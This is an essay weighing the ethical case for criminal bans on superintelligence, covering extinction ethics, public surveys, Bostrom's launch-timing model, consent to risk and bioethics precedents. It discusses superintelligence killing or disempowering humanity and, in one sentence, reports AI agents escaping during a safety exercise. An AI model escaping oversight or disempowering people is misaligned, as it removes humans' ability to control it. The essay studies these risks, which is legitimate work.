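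Giving future lives this much weight would justify almost any AI ban, and much else. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, whom Torres quotes, saw that it made "a universal refusal to propagate the human species" the greatest of conceivable crimes, even though nobody need die early. Kellis and Torres (2025), in *How Might Health Care Think About the Ethics of Human Extinction?*, suggest that health workers who took this view might try to keep people from getting contraceptives if the population were collapsing. A utilitarian can rightly reply that forcing people to have children would cause misery, but on this view hardly any amount of misery would outweigh 500 trillion lives.

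Parfit himself didn't accept the total view, which leads to what he named the Repugnant Conclusion, that a vast population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent. The premise isn't popular either. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked 183 Americans whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, and their answers averaged 4.45 on a scale with a midpoint of 4.

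The sum could also be negative. David Benatar argues that coming into existence is always a harm and that an empty world would therefore be better than ours, though he accepts only voluntary extinction. Handfield argues that the strongest reasons for prolonging the species come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. He thinks impartial reasons are likely to favour ending it eventually. Few people would want a criminal statute whose justification might become an argument against it if the forecast changed.

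### Humankind as a thing worth keeping

In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen notes that it is odd to explain why extinction is bad by pointing to the deaths, since billions of people will also die if humanity carries on, many of them horribly and too young. The difference is that others will survive them, and Mogensen asks why that matters.

Johann Frick argues in "On the Survival of Humanity" (2017) that humanity is valuable for its own sake. Fanciullo explains that Frick groups humanity with natural wonders, great works of art and cultures, and holds that anyone who responds properly to such value will be disposed to ensure that humanity survives. This view avoids utilitarian calculations about how many people should exist. Someone who loves the Welsh language can want it to survive without wanting as many Welsh speakers as possible, and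 the same is true of humanity. Frick's view also explains why losing the last 80 million people would be different from losing any other 80 million, without assuming that extinction harms people who are never born.

The view assumes that something can matter without mattering to anyone. Coghlan tests this assumption by imagining that the last human, who is also the only creature left with feelings, decides to destroy the Earth's plants and landscapes, which nobody will suffer from or miss. Coghlan doubts that a person who really marvelled at the Earth could be indifferent to its destruction just because nobody would be there to see it. Many readers will share that doubt, but they may only be judging the character of a person who would do such a thing.

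Frick has a harder time explaining how much weight humanity's value should carry. Few of us would leave a stranger in a burning museum to rescue a painting, however great. If humanity has the same sort of value as a painting or a rainforest, it is unclear how much of that value would justify withholding medicines that a forbidden AI system would have discovered. It is also unclear what exactly has this value. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns observes in *‘Humanity’* that most people, when pressed, use the word to mean something almost like a corporation that exists apart from its members, rather than all living humans. Many of them include their reasons for valuing humanity in the definition. Finneron-Burns doesn't call that a mistake, but a statute that used such a definition would settle the argument over humanity's value in advance. Frick leaves open what would count as humanity's survival.

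The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas went further and argued for a duty. On Torres's account, Jonas thought humans are the only creatures we know of who can take moral responsibility for what they do, and so are "the foothold for a moral universe in the physical world". If they vanished, morality would vanish with them. Jonas therefore held that people must not act in ways whose effects destroy the future possibility of such life. This duty is not owed to any particular future person, so the non-identity problem doesn't apply to it. He also held that nobody may gamble with the existence or the essence of humanity.

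That last principle suits a prohibition much better than anything in Frick, because supporters would not have to weigh humanity against the technology's benefits. But taken strictly, it forbids too much. Research on dangerous viruses carries a tiny chance of ending humanity, as does keeping nuclear weapons as a deterrent, and giving them up might too. Jonas therefore needs a threshold below which a risk no longer counts as a gamble, and setting one means weighing humanity against benefits again. His duty also depends on the premise that a universe with morality in it ought to exist. Jonas supported this premise with a philosophy of nature that most voters have never heard of and many would reject.

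### What the living would lose

Samuel Scheffler considers what people who already exist would lose if humanity were going to end. He asks us to imagine that we will live out our natural lives, but that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after we die. Our own lives would be no shorter, yet Scheffler thinks most of us would lose heart. Looking for a cure that would take fifty years to find would seem pointless, and perhaps so would writing a novel or repairing a church. In Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, he concludes that, in one specific sense, humanity's survival matters more to us than our own, because the prospect of humanity's end would do far more than the prospect of our own deaths to undermine our ability to care about other things.

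Scheffler's argument gives humanity's survival importance without relying on impersonal value or unborn victims. But people lose heart only if they see the end coming, and a system that killed everyone overnight without warning would leave nobody time to despair. One could reply that a researcher's life's work has failed if no patient ever benefits, whether or not she finds out. Parfit considered a similar case, in which the painter Turner's wish for a gallery of his own is ignored a century after his death, and thought we may find it implausible that this is bad for Turner. Scheffler's argument also applies only to extinction in the fairly near future. Astronomers expect the Sun to make the Earth uninhabitable eventually, and few people lose heart over it. This limit hardly matters for an AI ban, since supporters fear an extinction within the lifetimes of people now living.

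Other philosophers think only the effects on people matter. Finneron-Burns, in "What's Wrong with Human Extinction?" (2017), starts from contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Only someone with a life of their own can reject a principle, so she counts the pain, early deaths and psychological trauma of existing people, but not the births that never happen or the loss of civilisation as such. In a passage that Torres quotes, she accepts that if extinction had no involuntary bad effects on current people, it "would not be wrong".

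Torres distinguishes Going Extinct, the process, from Being Extinct, the state afterwards. People who hold "equivalence views" think only the process can be bad, while those who hold "further-loss views" think the state is an additional loss. Torres mostly accepts an equivalence view. On this view, if an AI system persuaded everyone, by honest argument, to stop having children, there would be nothing wrong with the result, though a massacre with the same result would be as bad as anything could be. Sudden, painless death is a harder case. Epicurus denied that death harms the person who dies, but laws against painless murder rest on the assumption that it does.

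Kellis and Torres offer a cleaner test than Parfit's. One world has 11 billion people and another has 10 billion, and the same kind of catastrophe kills 10 billion in each. Humanity ends only in the smaller world. Someone with an equivalence view must say that causing the catastrophe there was no more wrong than causing it in the larger world. (The larger world might even be worse, as it has a billion people left to grieve.) If that sounds mistaken, part of the reason may be what Torres calls the "no-ordinary-catastrophe thesis". People who knew that everyone was dying would lose the comfort of thinking that their children or their country would go on, which is an additional harm to the living. But we can stipulate that nobody knew. Any sense of loss that remains is either evidence for a further-loss view or a result of mistakenly imagining ourselves on the empty Earth, mourning it.

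### What people say when asked

Schubert and colleagues put Parfit's question to the public, but their catastrophe killed 80 per cent of people instead of Parfit's 99, to make recovery more plausible. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, 80 per cent dead and everyone dead. Those who ranked them in that order then said whether the difference between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third was greater. In the main study, the researchers randomly assigned 1,251 British participants to one of five versions of the question. They repeated the study with 855 Americans. The table gives the share who thought the second difference, between 80 per cent dead and everyone dead, was greater.

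| Version of the question | British sample | American sample |
|---|---|---|
| People die | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile | 47% | 29% |
| People die, with a reminder that survivors could have a long future | 50% | 39% |
| People die, but any survivors' descendants enjoy a utopia | 77% | 67% |

Parfit was right about most people. Schubert and colleagues conclude that participants focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long term, since answers change when the victims are zebras or when participants are reminded of the future. The sterilisation result is less secure because its difference from the basic version was not statistically significant in the American sample. Among 196 Oxford students, who saw only the basic and utopian versions, 37 per cent picked the final step in the basic version and 77 per cent in the utopian one. In a separate sample of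 71 people who regarded reducing existential risk as the most important cause, 86 per cent picked the final step without prompting. Many people who campaign about extinction therefore start from a judgment that most of the public does not share.

Neglect of the future can't be the whole explanation. Half of the British participants who were reminded about the future still thought the deaths of the first 80 per cent of people mattered more than the deaths of the rest. In the utopian version, humanity recovers and there are no more wars or sadness, but no legislator can promise that future.

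The question is also a stricter test than it seems. In a world of eight billion, the first step kills 6.4 billion people and the last step kills 1.6 billion. To call the last step greater, a participant has to think that the end of humanity is worse than another 4.8 billion deaths. Someone who thought it as bad as three billion deaths would see a huge further loss in extinction, but would still be counted among those who do not find it "uniquely bad". So the results are evidence against Parfit's ranking, but hardly any evidence against the idea that something is lost besides the lives.

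Later surveys suggest that most people do believe in such a loss. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked two American samples and one Chinese sample whether extinction within about a century would be bad, though they did not repeat the comparison. Between 66 and 70 per cent said yes, 21 to 27 per cent said neither good nor bad, and the rest said good. The reasons Americans endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those dying. On average, they thought extinction would be bad even if it were painless.

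The samples were small (the Chinese one had 143 people), and the answers date from 2022 to 2024, before the current bills. The answers also depend on how the question is asked. In one American sample, 63 per cent of people agreed that reducing extinction risk should be society's very highest priority, but when people in another sample ranked eight issues, reducing extinction risk came sixth.

### Successors, and survivors without power

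All of this assumes that extinction leaves nobody behind, but the feared AI systems would still exist. In *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, Torres (2025) warns that different meanings of "human extinction" can lead to conflicting conclusions about which future is best. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". Torres points out that, by this definition, a superintelligence could kill every member of *Homo sapiens* without causing human extinction. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who defend giving great weight to the far future, extend "human" to any descendants with at least our moral status, biological or not.

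The total view therefore doesn't reliably support a permanent ban. Most of the 10⁵⁸ lives in its largest estimate would be digital. If that many AI successors would live happily, a utilitarian who accepted the calculation would want someone to build them, and might regard a permanent ban as the greater catastrophe. Whether the successors had any use for humans would matter little to the total. Such a utilitarian could still support a moratorium until people knew whether the machines would feel anything and whether their lives would be good.

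Frick's view gives more protection, provided that the value lies in this species and its cultures, just as putting up a better building on a cathedral's site does not preserve the cathedral. For Scheffler, it would depend on whether living people could see the successors as carrying on what they care about. A machine might finish a physicist's theory, but it could not be the patient for whom a doctor had hoped to find a cure. Finneron-Burns and Torres can condemn a violent replacement because it involves killing, but they have no obvious objection if people freely choose to have no children and leave the planet to machines.

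Disempowerment divides these philosophers differently than extinction does. A utilitarian would not object to wise machines ruling over people who live comfortably, unless the machines later made worse use of the future than humans would have. Contractualists have a better case against it than one might expect, because people alive now could reasonably reject a principle that let a company end their collective self-government without asking them, even if the company's system then looked after them well. That objection relies on existing people's interests and disappears if they consent.

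Jonas seems to offer the strongest objection, since humans who no longer answer for their own future have lost much of the responsibility he wanted to preserve. But his model of responsibility was a parent caring for a newborn, and people could go on caring for their children under almost any government. He would have to say that humans must be responsible for the world as a whole as well as in their private lives. Many people feel this way, including some who campaign for bans, but it is a claim about how humans ought to live and has little to do with whether they survive.

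### What a criminal law can rest on

People can go to prison under a criminal law whether or not they accept the philosophy behind it, so legislators in a divided society do better to rely on reasons that citizens with very different beliefs can share. Nearly everyone can accept that killing people against their will is terrible. Torres finds that even most of those who think an empty world would be better accept this. This reason, which concerns harm to individuals rather than the loss of humanity, is enough to justify punishing someone who recklessly endangers everybody.

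Scheffler's argument can also win broad support, because it appeals to what people already care about. Courts respect such concerns when they enforce a will, even though the person who wrote it will never know. Frick's argument has some precedent too. The US Endangered Species Act allows up to a year in prison for knowingly killing a protected animal, and a citizen can support it without believing that the animal has rights. But a year is much less than the life sentence in ControlAI's draft or the 20 years that Sanders and Casar propose. If the value of humankind is like that of other irreplaceable things, it can justify an offence without a victim, but drafters who want penalties of that size have to justify them by the deaths.

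The total view and Jonas's duty are poor public foundations for a criminal law. The total view would make universal childlessness a crime, and accepting Jonas's duty means accepting a contested account of why morality must exist. People who hold these views can still vote for a ban that others support for different reasons, as usually happens with legislation. People with any of the views discussed here, except the fringe who want humanity dead, could support a ban on systems likely to kill everyone. A ban on systems that would leave everyone alive but no longer in charge might not have the same support.

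## Do the interests of people now alive justify a ban by themselves?

The simplest argument for banning superintelligence is that extinction would kill everyone now alive, and governments routinely stop companies from gambling with people's lives. This argument needs no view about the species or the distant future. The world had about 8.2 billion people in 2025, so a 1 per cent chance of extinction means 82 million deaths on average. In that year, 63 million people died from all causes, according to the running count in Ritchie and Mathieu's *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (2023).

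In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Häggström (2025) calculates that even a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone means 8,000 deaths on average, "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". He doesn't treat this as decisive, because philosophers still disagree about whether to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses. That doubt hardly applies to a 1 per cent risk, since people insure their houses against fires that are less likely than that.

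Extinction would kill everyone or nobody, so an average of this kind does not forecast the number of deaths in a given year, as it roughly does for road accidents. The figure matters because it reflects the risk to each person. A 1 per cent chance of death is slightly worse than the average person's chance of dying from any cause in a year, which is 7.7 in 1,000 according to INED's *All countries*, a table from the French demographic institute. No regulator would let a chemical firm expose a town of 10,000 people to a 1 per cent chance of a fatal explosion to make paint cheaper.

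The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2 per cent chance of extinction from AI, partly because AI might save people from other disasters. He calls the highest risk a person would accept their "Faust parameter". Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each product separately. If every new model carried a separate 2 per cent risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

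### Victims without names

Opponents of a ban can point out that nobody can name a person whom superintelligence will kill. *Identified Versus Statistical Lives* (Cohen, Daniels and Eyal, 2015) describes a general tendency to help identified people more readily than people who will suffer just as badly but can't yet be identified. A mining town might spend a million pounds to dig out one trapped man but refuse to spend the same on ventilation that would save three men over the next decade. Cohen and colleagues link this tendency to spending that favours treatment over prevention.

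The town's position has some merit, because the trapped man will almost certainly die without help, while each of his workmates faces only a small risk. His claim on the money is therefore stronger than any one of theirs. But three of the workmates will die, and by then everyone will know who they are. If the town could ignore them just because nobody yet knows which three will die, most safety laws would be a mistake.

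Extinction doesn't fit the contrast between identified and statistical victims well. Birth registers already list most of the people it would kill, and the only unknown is whether they will die of it. The people a ban might harm are closer to identified victims, because many of them are already in hospital. A patient with motor neurone disease, for example, is an identifiable person facing near-certain death, and a superintelligence might find a cure in time. So the tendency to favour identified people may work against a ban.

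Public health has a similar conflict, which John (2014) examines in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose noticed that helping many people at low risk can save more lives than helping a few at high risk, even though few of the many benefit much. Someone who wants to save the most people and someone who wants to save those in most danger will then disagree, even if both care only about individuals.

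### Adding the benefits to the sum

Everyone now alive will eventually die, and a superintelligence that people could control might postpone their deaths. Bostrom (2026) takes this into account in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette. He takes a "person-affecting" perspective, counting only the interests of people who already exist, and leaves the value of future generations for later work.

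Suppose a person expects to live L more years without superintelligence and M more years if it is built successfully, and that a failed attempt kills everyone immediately. If the risk of failure is x, building it gives that person an average of (1 − x) × M more years, which is more than L when x is below 1 − L/M.

| Years left without superintelligence | Years left if it succeeds | Break-even risk |
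|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 33% |
| 40 | 80 | 50% |
| 40 | 1,400 | 97% |

Bostrom gets the 40 years by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from a life expectancy of roughly 73. He gets the 1,400 years by assuming that medicine could permanently give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07 per cent of such people die each year, mostly from external causes, and one divided by 0.0007 is roughly 1,400. He calls this conservative, since a superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. The 97 per cent still depends on a guess about medicine that does not yet exist. If a superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the break-even risk would be 33 per cent.

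People also don't value every year equally. Bostrom remarks that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them on the spot. That is the bet in the middle row of the table, and under the formula it is fair. Anyone who would refuse it must put the break-even risk there below 50 per cent. The break-even risk also falls if people value later years less than earlier ones. With a discount of 3 per cent a year, Bostrom's middle assumption, his formulas give a break-even risk of about 44 per cent instead of 97 for a choice between building now and never building.

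An average also hides conflicts between people. Suppose success adds 20 years to everyone's life. A man of 80 who expects 8 more years gains from a launch at any risk below 71 per cent, while a child who expects 75 more years loses at any risk above 21 per cent. Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than comfortable people, and he argues that a government that gives priority to the worst off should hurry for their sake. One reply is that people over 70 have already had a full life, so the young have more to lose. Bostrom thinks this reply confuses age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it.

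### What a year of waiting costs

Supporters of a moratorium can propose building later, rather than now or never. On Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or just under 0.8 per cent of the population. If a successful launch would end these deaths immediately, waiting a year saves lives on balance when it cuts the risk of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points. The required cut is slightly smaller when the risk is high, because some people who die during the wait would have died in the launch anyway. A fall from 10 per cent to 9.3 per cent would justify a one-year wait. A ten-year moratorium would have to bring the same 10 per cent risk below 3 per cent.

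These figures rest on assumptions that favor the opponents of delay. If a superintelligence could prevent only half of the deaths, delay would need to reduce the risk by only half as much to be justified. The calculation also counts a death at 90 the same as a death at 9. That is reasonable if both people would otherwise live for another 1,400 years, but if medicine could give the older person only a few more years, waiting would sacrifice far fewer years of life.

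Bostrom's own timing model favours an earlier launch. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* assumes that research cuts the risk of killing everyone by a fixed proportion each year, then calculates which launch date gives people now alive the most expected years of life. In the model, if the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about eight months. If it starts at 50 per cent, the best wait is a little over nine years. In both cases, the risk at launch is still about 19 per cent.

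The eight-month wait is so short largely because the model turns 40 years of remaining life into a constant one-in-forty chance of dying every year, or 2.5 per cent, for people of every age. In reality most people die late in life, and the share of the population that dies each year is less than a third of that. Using something close to the real death rate in Bostrom's formula lengthens the wait to roughly ten years and lowers the risk at launch to about 7 per cent. So a long moratorium can serve the people now alive even on his hopeful assumptions about medicine, but only if the waiting makes the technology safer.

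A permanent ban is harder to defend on the interests of people now alive alone. In Bostrom's basic model, never building superintelligence is best only when the risk is extremely high and research does almost nothing to reduce it. If the future is discounted, never building it is best in more cases, including when the risk stays at 50 per cent, but not when research makes steady progress. Someone who wants a permanent ban for the sake of people now alive therefore has to believe that the risk will always be high or that the medical benefits will be modest.

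Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest once developers have a system capable of superintelligence and can study it. He would therefore have developers reach that point quickly, then pause for months or perhaps a few years before releasing the system widely. The British bill would stop them from reaching that point. But Bostrom's model assumes that all of the danger comes at launch, and a system could escape while researchers were still studying it, much as OpenAI's agents escaped during a safety exercise. If such an escape is likely, the pause has to come before anyone builds the system.

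Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Work might move to secret military programmes or to less careful countries, and computing power might accumulate during the pause, making progress more explosive when it ended. A moratorium might also become a permanent ban, especially under a strict international agreement that left nowhere for development to continue. These are serious objections to a badly designed moratorium, though he doesn't estimate how likely any of these outcomes is.

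### What the model leaves out

Bostrom says that his analysis in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* doesn't by itself support any particular policy, but readers may miss that. In the AI research newsletter *Import AI 445*, Clark (2026) headed his summary of the paper with the words "so we should go for it". One commenter in a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong predicted this kind of reading.

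The same commenter objected that the surgery comparison leaves out the patient's wishes. People want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they understand. Because people alive now hold these preferences, a legislator who cares only about the living should still count them. Bostrom replied that his paper does consider people's concern for their families, which can favor either delay or haste, since grandparents may want a delay for their grandchildren's sake and grandchildren may want haste for their grandparents'. On humanity's future, he pointed out that voters and governments spend little on people who are not yet born. He added that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered, and was working out what one part of a more complicated view implies.

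Low spending on the future is weak evidence that people would accept a high risk of having none. Someone can fail to save for their grandchildren and still be appalled at a bet that might kill those grandchildren. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, a 2026 reply to Bostrom, expects that most people would reject even a 1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. The blogger Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, believes that everyone now alive would accept some risk of death in return for immortality. Neither cites a survey. Both could be right, because Decker doesn't say how large a risk people would accept.

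The break-even formula also leaves out outcomes worse than death. Another LessWrong commenter feared that the owners of an obedient superintelligence might keep everyone else in permanent servitude. A person who thought that fate worse than dying would have to count it as a loss greater than all their remaining years, and a longer life would make the loss greater still. Even a small chance of it would therefore lower the risk they could accept.

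Medicine could also advance without superintelligence. If success would give a person 100 more years of life, the break-even risk is 60 per cent for someone who otherwise expects 40 more years, but only 20 per cent if ordinary research raises that expectation to 80. Bostrom agrees that better longevity medicine would be a reason to wait. The scope of a prohibition therefore matters. If a law banned superintelligence but let researchers use narrower AI on cancer or dementia, patients would lose only the cures that the permitted systems could not find. They could lose more under Sanders and Casar's bill, because it would also pause other advanced AI.

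### Risking lives without asking

Bostrom notes in a footnote that the risk in his model could also represent the share of the population that a launch is expected to kill. On that reading, a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 97 per cent of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would let a company do the second, however many years of life it added in total. People now alive have rights as well as expected years of life, so a good expected outcome does not remove the need for their consent, just as a surgeon with excellent results must still ask the patient.

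Häggström imagines a taxi driver who asks a family whether he should try to jump a bridge that is opening, which would save five minutes at a 1 per cent risk of killing them all. Unlike the driver, the physicists of the Manhattan Project went ahead without consulting anyone outside, though they had not entirely ruled out that the first nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere. That they turned out to be right about the physics doesn't settle whether they were entitled to take the risk.

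Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would forbid far too much, since a single person could veto any dam, airport or power station. He also reports the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's view that anything less should not be called informed consent, because individuals could not opt out. Häggström therefore asks for the collective agreement of a well-informed public, and in his reply to Bostrom he suggests a solid majority of the world's population. Whether a majority could bind the rest is a question more about political authority than about personal rights.

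A person can ask how large a risk others may fairly impose on her without adding up everyone's gains and losses. Decker argues that objecting to risk as such is hypocritical, because everyone who drives to work or spreads a cold puts others in danger. He infers that once people start arguing about how much risk is too much, they have conceded that only consequences matter. But the risks of driving can be fair because drivers mostly benefit from the practice that endangers them, they obey rules that keep the danger low, and insurance pays the people they injure. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* concerns this sort of everyday practice and notes that people often treat compensation as part of what makes it permissible. Compensation would be impossible after an extinction, because nobody would be left to receive it.

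A ban also puts patients at risk without their consent, because a forbidden system might have cured them. Most people think that killing is worse than failing to save, but preventing a rescue is closer to killing than standing by is. Drug regulators do something similar when they withhold an untested medicine from a dying patient. Many people object to that because the patient is risking only her own life. They would object much less if the medicine had a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone else in the hospital.

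### Judging prospects or outcomes

Contractualists, who ask which principles nobody could reasonably reject, disagree about how to apply that test to risk. Ex ante contractualists judge each person's prospects before anyone knows how things will turn out. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) explains that the strongest individual claim then wins, and that each person's claim depends on how a policy can be expected to affect them. Ex post contractualists look at the burdens people actually bear. T. M. Scanlon, who set out contractualism in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), originally refused to discount a person's complaint just because the harm was unlikely, but he later moved towards the ex ante view.

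Johann Frick defends the ex ante view in "Contractualism and Social Risk" (2015) with the case of a million children who will die of a virus unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a paralysed leg. Another would give each child a 99.9 per cent chance of full health and a 0.1 per cent chance of death. Every parent might reasonably prefer the riskier vaccine for their own child, and Frick thinks we may use it, although about 1,000 children will die. On a strict ex post view, each child who dies has a far more serious complaint than a child left with a paralysed leg would have.

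If Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years is right, nobody has an ex ante complaint against superintelligence until the risk is very high, because it improves almost everyone's prospects. Suppose instead that success would add only 20 years to each life and the risk is 30 per cent. A woman who expects 60 more years would have 56 on average with a launch, a loss of four. A dying man who expects one more year would have 14.7, a gain of 13.7. On the contractualist view, his claim is the strongest, so the launch should go ahead even if he alone gains and billions of people are in the woman's position. Few supporters of individual rights would welcome that conclusion. Frick doesn't think contractualism is the whole of morality, so he could still take the number of people affected into account in some other way.

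The ex ante view has a well-known problem with deliberate sacrifice. A programme that seized a few people at random every year for fatal medical experiments might raise everyone's life expectancy, and nobody would have a complaint beforehand. Frick rules out such a programme by requiring that each step be justifiable to every person at the time it is taken. The programme fails this test once the doctors are about to experiment on a particular person. The test wouldn't rule out building a superintelligence, because no step singles anybody out.

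Rüger concludes that contractualists should judge risks ex post. The usual worry is that this would forbid flying and building, since such activities are bound to kill someone in a large enough population. *The Luckless and the Doomed* addresses this problem and still defends the ex post view as a viable option. The risk of extinction differs because it is not certain to kill anyone. An ex post contractualist who gives full weight to a death only when somebody is sure to suffer it would have to discount the complaint by the chance of extinction, as the ex ante view does. The two views are therefore much closer on superintelligence than on vaccines. An ex post contractualist who refuses to discount at all would have a strong case for a ban, but would also have trouble allowing anything that might conceivably kill everyone.

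Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, proposes to discount complaints only for objective risk, meaning real chance in the world, and not for the decision-maker's ignorance. If training has already fixed an AI system's goals, a developer's estimate of a 10 per cent chance that it will kill everyone may mostly reflect what the developer doesn't know. The real chance might be close to zero or close to one. On Steuwer's view, the developer could not then answer a person's complaint by saying that death had seemed unlikely.

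Other philosophers argue that imposing a risk can itself be wrong. Rahul Kumar, in "Risking and Wronging" (2015), argues that exposing a person to danger can wrong her even if no harm results, because she was entitled to proper consideration from whoever exposed her. John Oberdiek, in *Imposing Risk* (2017), argues that the wrong is a loss of autonomy. Imposing a risk is like laying a trap across some of the paths open to a person, which leaves her fewer safe ways to live even if she never steps in it. Someone who dislikes living near a chemical plant can at least try to move, but a superintelligence would leave nobody a safe place to go. On either account, launching one recklessly could wrong everyone alive even if it turned out well, which makes an endangerment offence easier to defend.

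The public also cannot rely on developers' concern for their own survival. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more. An executive who would take a 20 per cent risk for the chance of a very long life may be rational, but he is making the same choice for eight billion people, many of whom would refuse it.

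Consent gives supporters of a ban a reason that doesn't depend on any forecast about medicine. It would apply even if the risk were below the break-even point, just as a surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient who would probably benefit. But on its own, it supports a ban only for as long as people refuse to consent to the launch.

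## How has bioethics justified bans in the name of the human species?

Lawmakers have banned reproductive cloning and heritable genome editing partly for the sake of the human species. Reproductive cloning means making a child with the same genes as another person. Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos so that descendants inherit the change. Nobody had made a child by either method when scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in February 1997. By January 1998, UNESCO and the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of nearly all European states, had both adopted texts against human cloning. The Council had also opened for signature a treaty that forbids heritable editing.

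Cloning and heritable genome editing were both dangerous to the children they might produce, which was enough to justify a ban for the time being. The barrister Niall Coghlan, in *Heritable human genome editing*, distinguishes such "pragmatic" reasons from "principled" ones, which would support a ban even on a safe technique. Protecting the species is a principled reason, so anyone who relies on it has to explain why cloning or editing would be wrong even if the children were healthy.

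### The texts of 1997

States adopted UNESCO's *Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights* (1997) unanimously. Article 1 bases the unity of "all members of the human family" on the human genome, and calls the genome the heritage of humanity "in a symbolic sense". Article 11 condemns reproductive cloning as contrary to human dignity. Under Article 24, UNESCO's bioethics committee should identify other practices that could be contrary to dignity, such as changes to inherited DNA. However, states took on only a moral commitment. The declaration is also an awkward basis for keeping the genome as it is, because Article 3 states that the genome "by its nature evolves".

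Eugenicists also claimed to be protecting the species. *Eugenics* (2021), an opinion by the French national ethics committee (CCNE), quotes a 1946 text by the biologist Julian Huxley, who became UNESCO's first director-general. Huxley feared that a "dead weight of genetic stupidity", weakness and disease would hold back progress, and he hoped that eugenics might become thinkable again. American officials sterilised some 50,000 people against their will between 1907 and 1963, and Nazi Germany sterilised about 400,000. An appeal to the species can therefore justify altering people as easily as banning such changes, unless something else settles what is good for the species. The 1997 drafters tried to settle it by tying the species to the equal dignity of its members.

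The Council of Europe's *Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (1997), known as the Oviedo Convention, binds the roughly thirty states that have ratified it. Its preamble calls for respect for each person "both as an individual and as a member of the human species". Article 13 allows doctors to modify the human genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and only if they do not aim "to introduce any modification in the genome of any descendants". Coghlan points out that states may not make exceptions to this article. A couple who could have a healthy child only through heritable editing would have to go without one.

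The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (1997) describes concerns at three levels: the individual, society and "the human species itself". No treaty on medicine contains a plainer appeal to humanity as a whole as a ground for prohibition. But the report hardly explains how the species could be harmed, and it doesn't mention extinction or infertility. The "ultimate fear" it describes is that someone will modify the genome to produce individuals or groups with "particular characteristics and required qualities".

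The report also accepts cancer treatments that may damage a patient's sperm or eggs, since the doctor does not intend the damage. The resulting mutation could pass to the patient's descendants just as an edit would. If the purpose of Article 13 were to keep the human genome unaltered, the doctor's intention would not matter, and states would at least have to make such patients delay having children. Article 13 makes more sense as a rule against designing people, because of the power this would give the designers over the people they make.

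Article 13 is also in tension with Article 2 of the same treaty, which puts the interests of the human being above the sole interest of society or science. In the case of the couple who want a healthy child, the child has the most at stake and might benefit from editing, but the treaty forbids it in the name of the human species.

### The French crimes against the human species

France wrote protection of the human species into its civil and criminal law. The government's 1992 bioethics bill, as quoted in a Sénat report, aimed to protect the genetic heritage "and, through it, the human species". Parliament passed it in 1994. *Article 16-4 of the French Civil Code* begins, "No one may harm the integrity of the human species." It then forbids eugenic practices that tend to organise the selection of persons, attempts to bring about the birth of a cloned child, and genetic changes aimed at modifying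 a person's descendants. The idea behind the article, which bioethicists call "species integrity", is that the human species has a nature or genome that the law should protect from alteration.

French legislation of 1994 made eugenic selection an offence under the heading "protection of the human species", according to the *Circulaire du 19 janvier 1995*, a government guide to the new offences. In 2004 Parliament made the criminal law harsher by creating "crimes against the human species", placed directly after crimes against humanity in the Penal Code. AP-HP's *Présentation sommaire de la loi n° 2004-800 du 6 août 2004* (2005), a summary by the Paris public hospitals, lists two of these crimes, organised eugenic selection and reproductive cloning. Each carries 30 years in prison and a fine of €7.5 million. Joining a group that prepares either crime carries a life sentence, so a conspirator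 can face a longer sentence than someone who commits the crime alone.

French law can also apply to these crimes when they are committed abroad. In 2004, the deputy Georges Fenech asked the justice minister in *Question écrite n° 46147* how the new law would apply to sects whose doctrine rests on such practices. The minister replied that a French leader of a foreign sect could stand trial in France for cloning abroad, even if it was legal there. French law also punishes propaganda for cloning, including on websites accessible in France.

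Heritable editing is not on the list of crimes against the human species, so a doctor who edited a single embryo to prevent a disease would breach the Civil Code but would not, by that alone, commit such a crime. A doctor who cloned somebody would commit one, although a clone adds no new genes to the species. The law's priorities are easier to understand if "species" means a community of people none of whom has been made to another's order, because they would be backwards if it meant a stock of genes.

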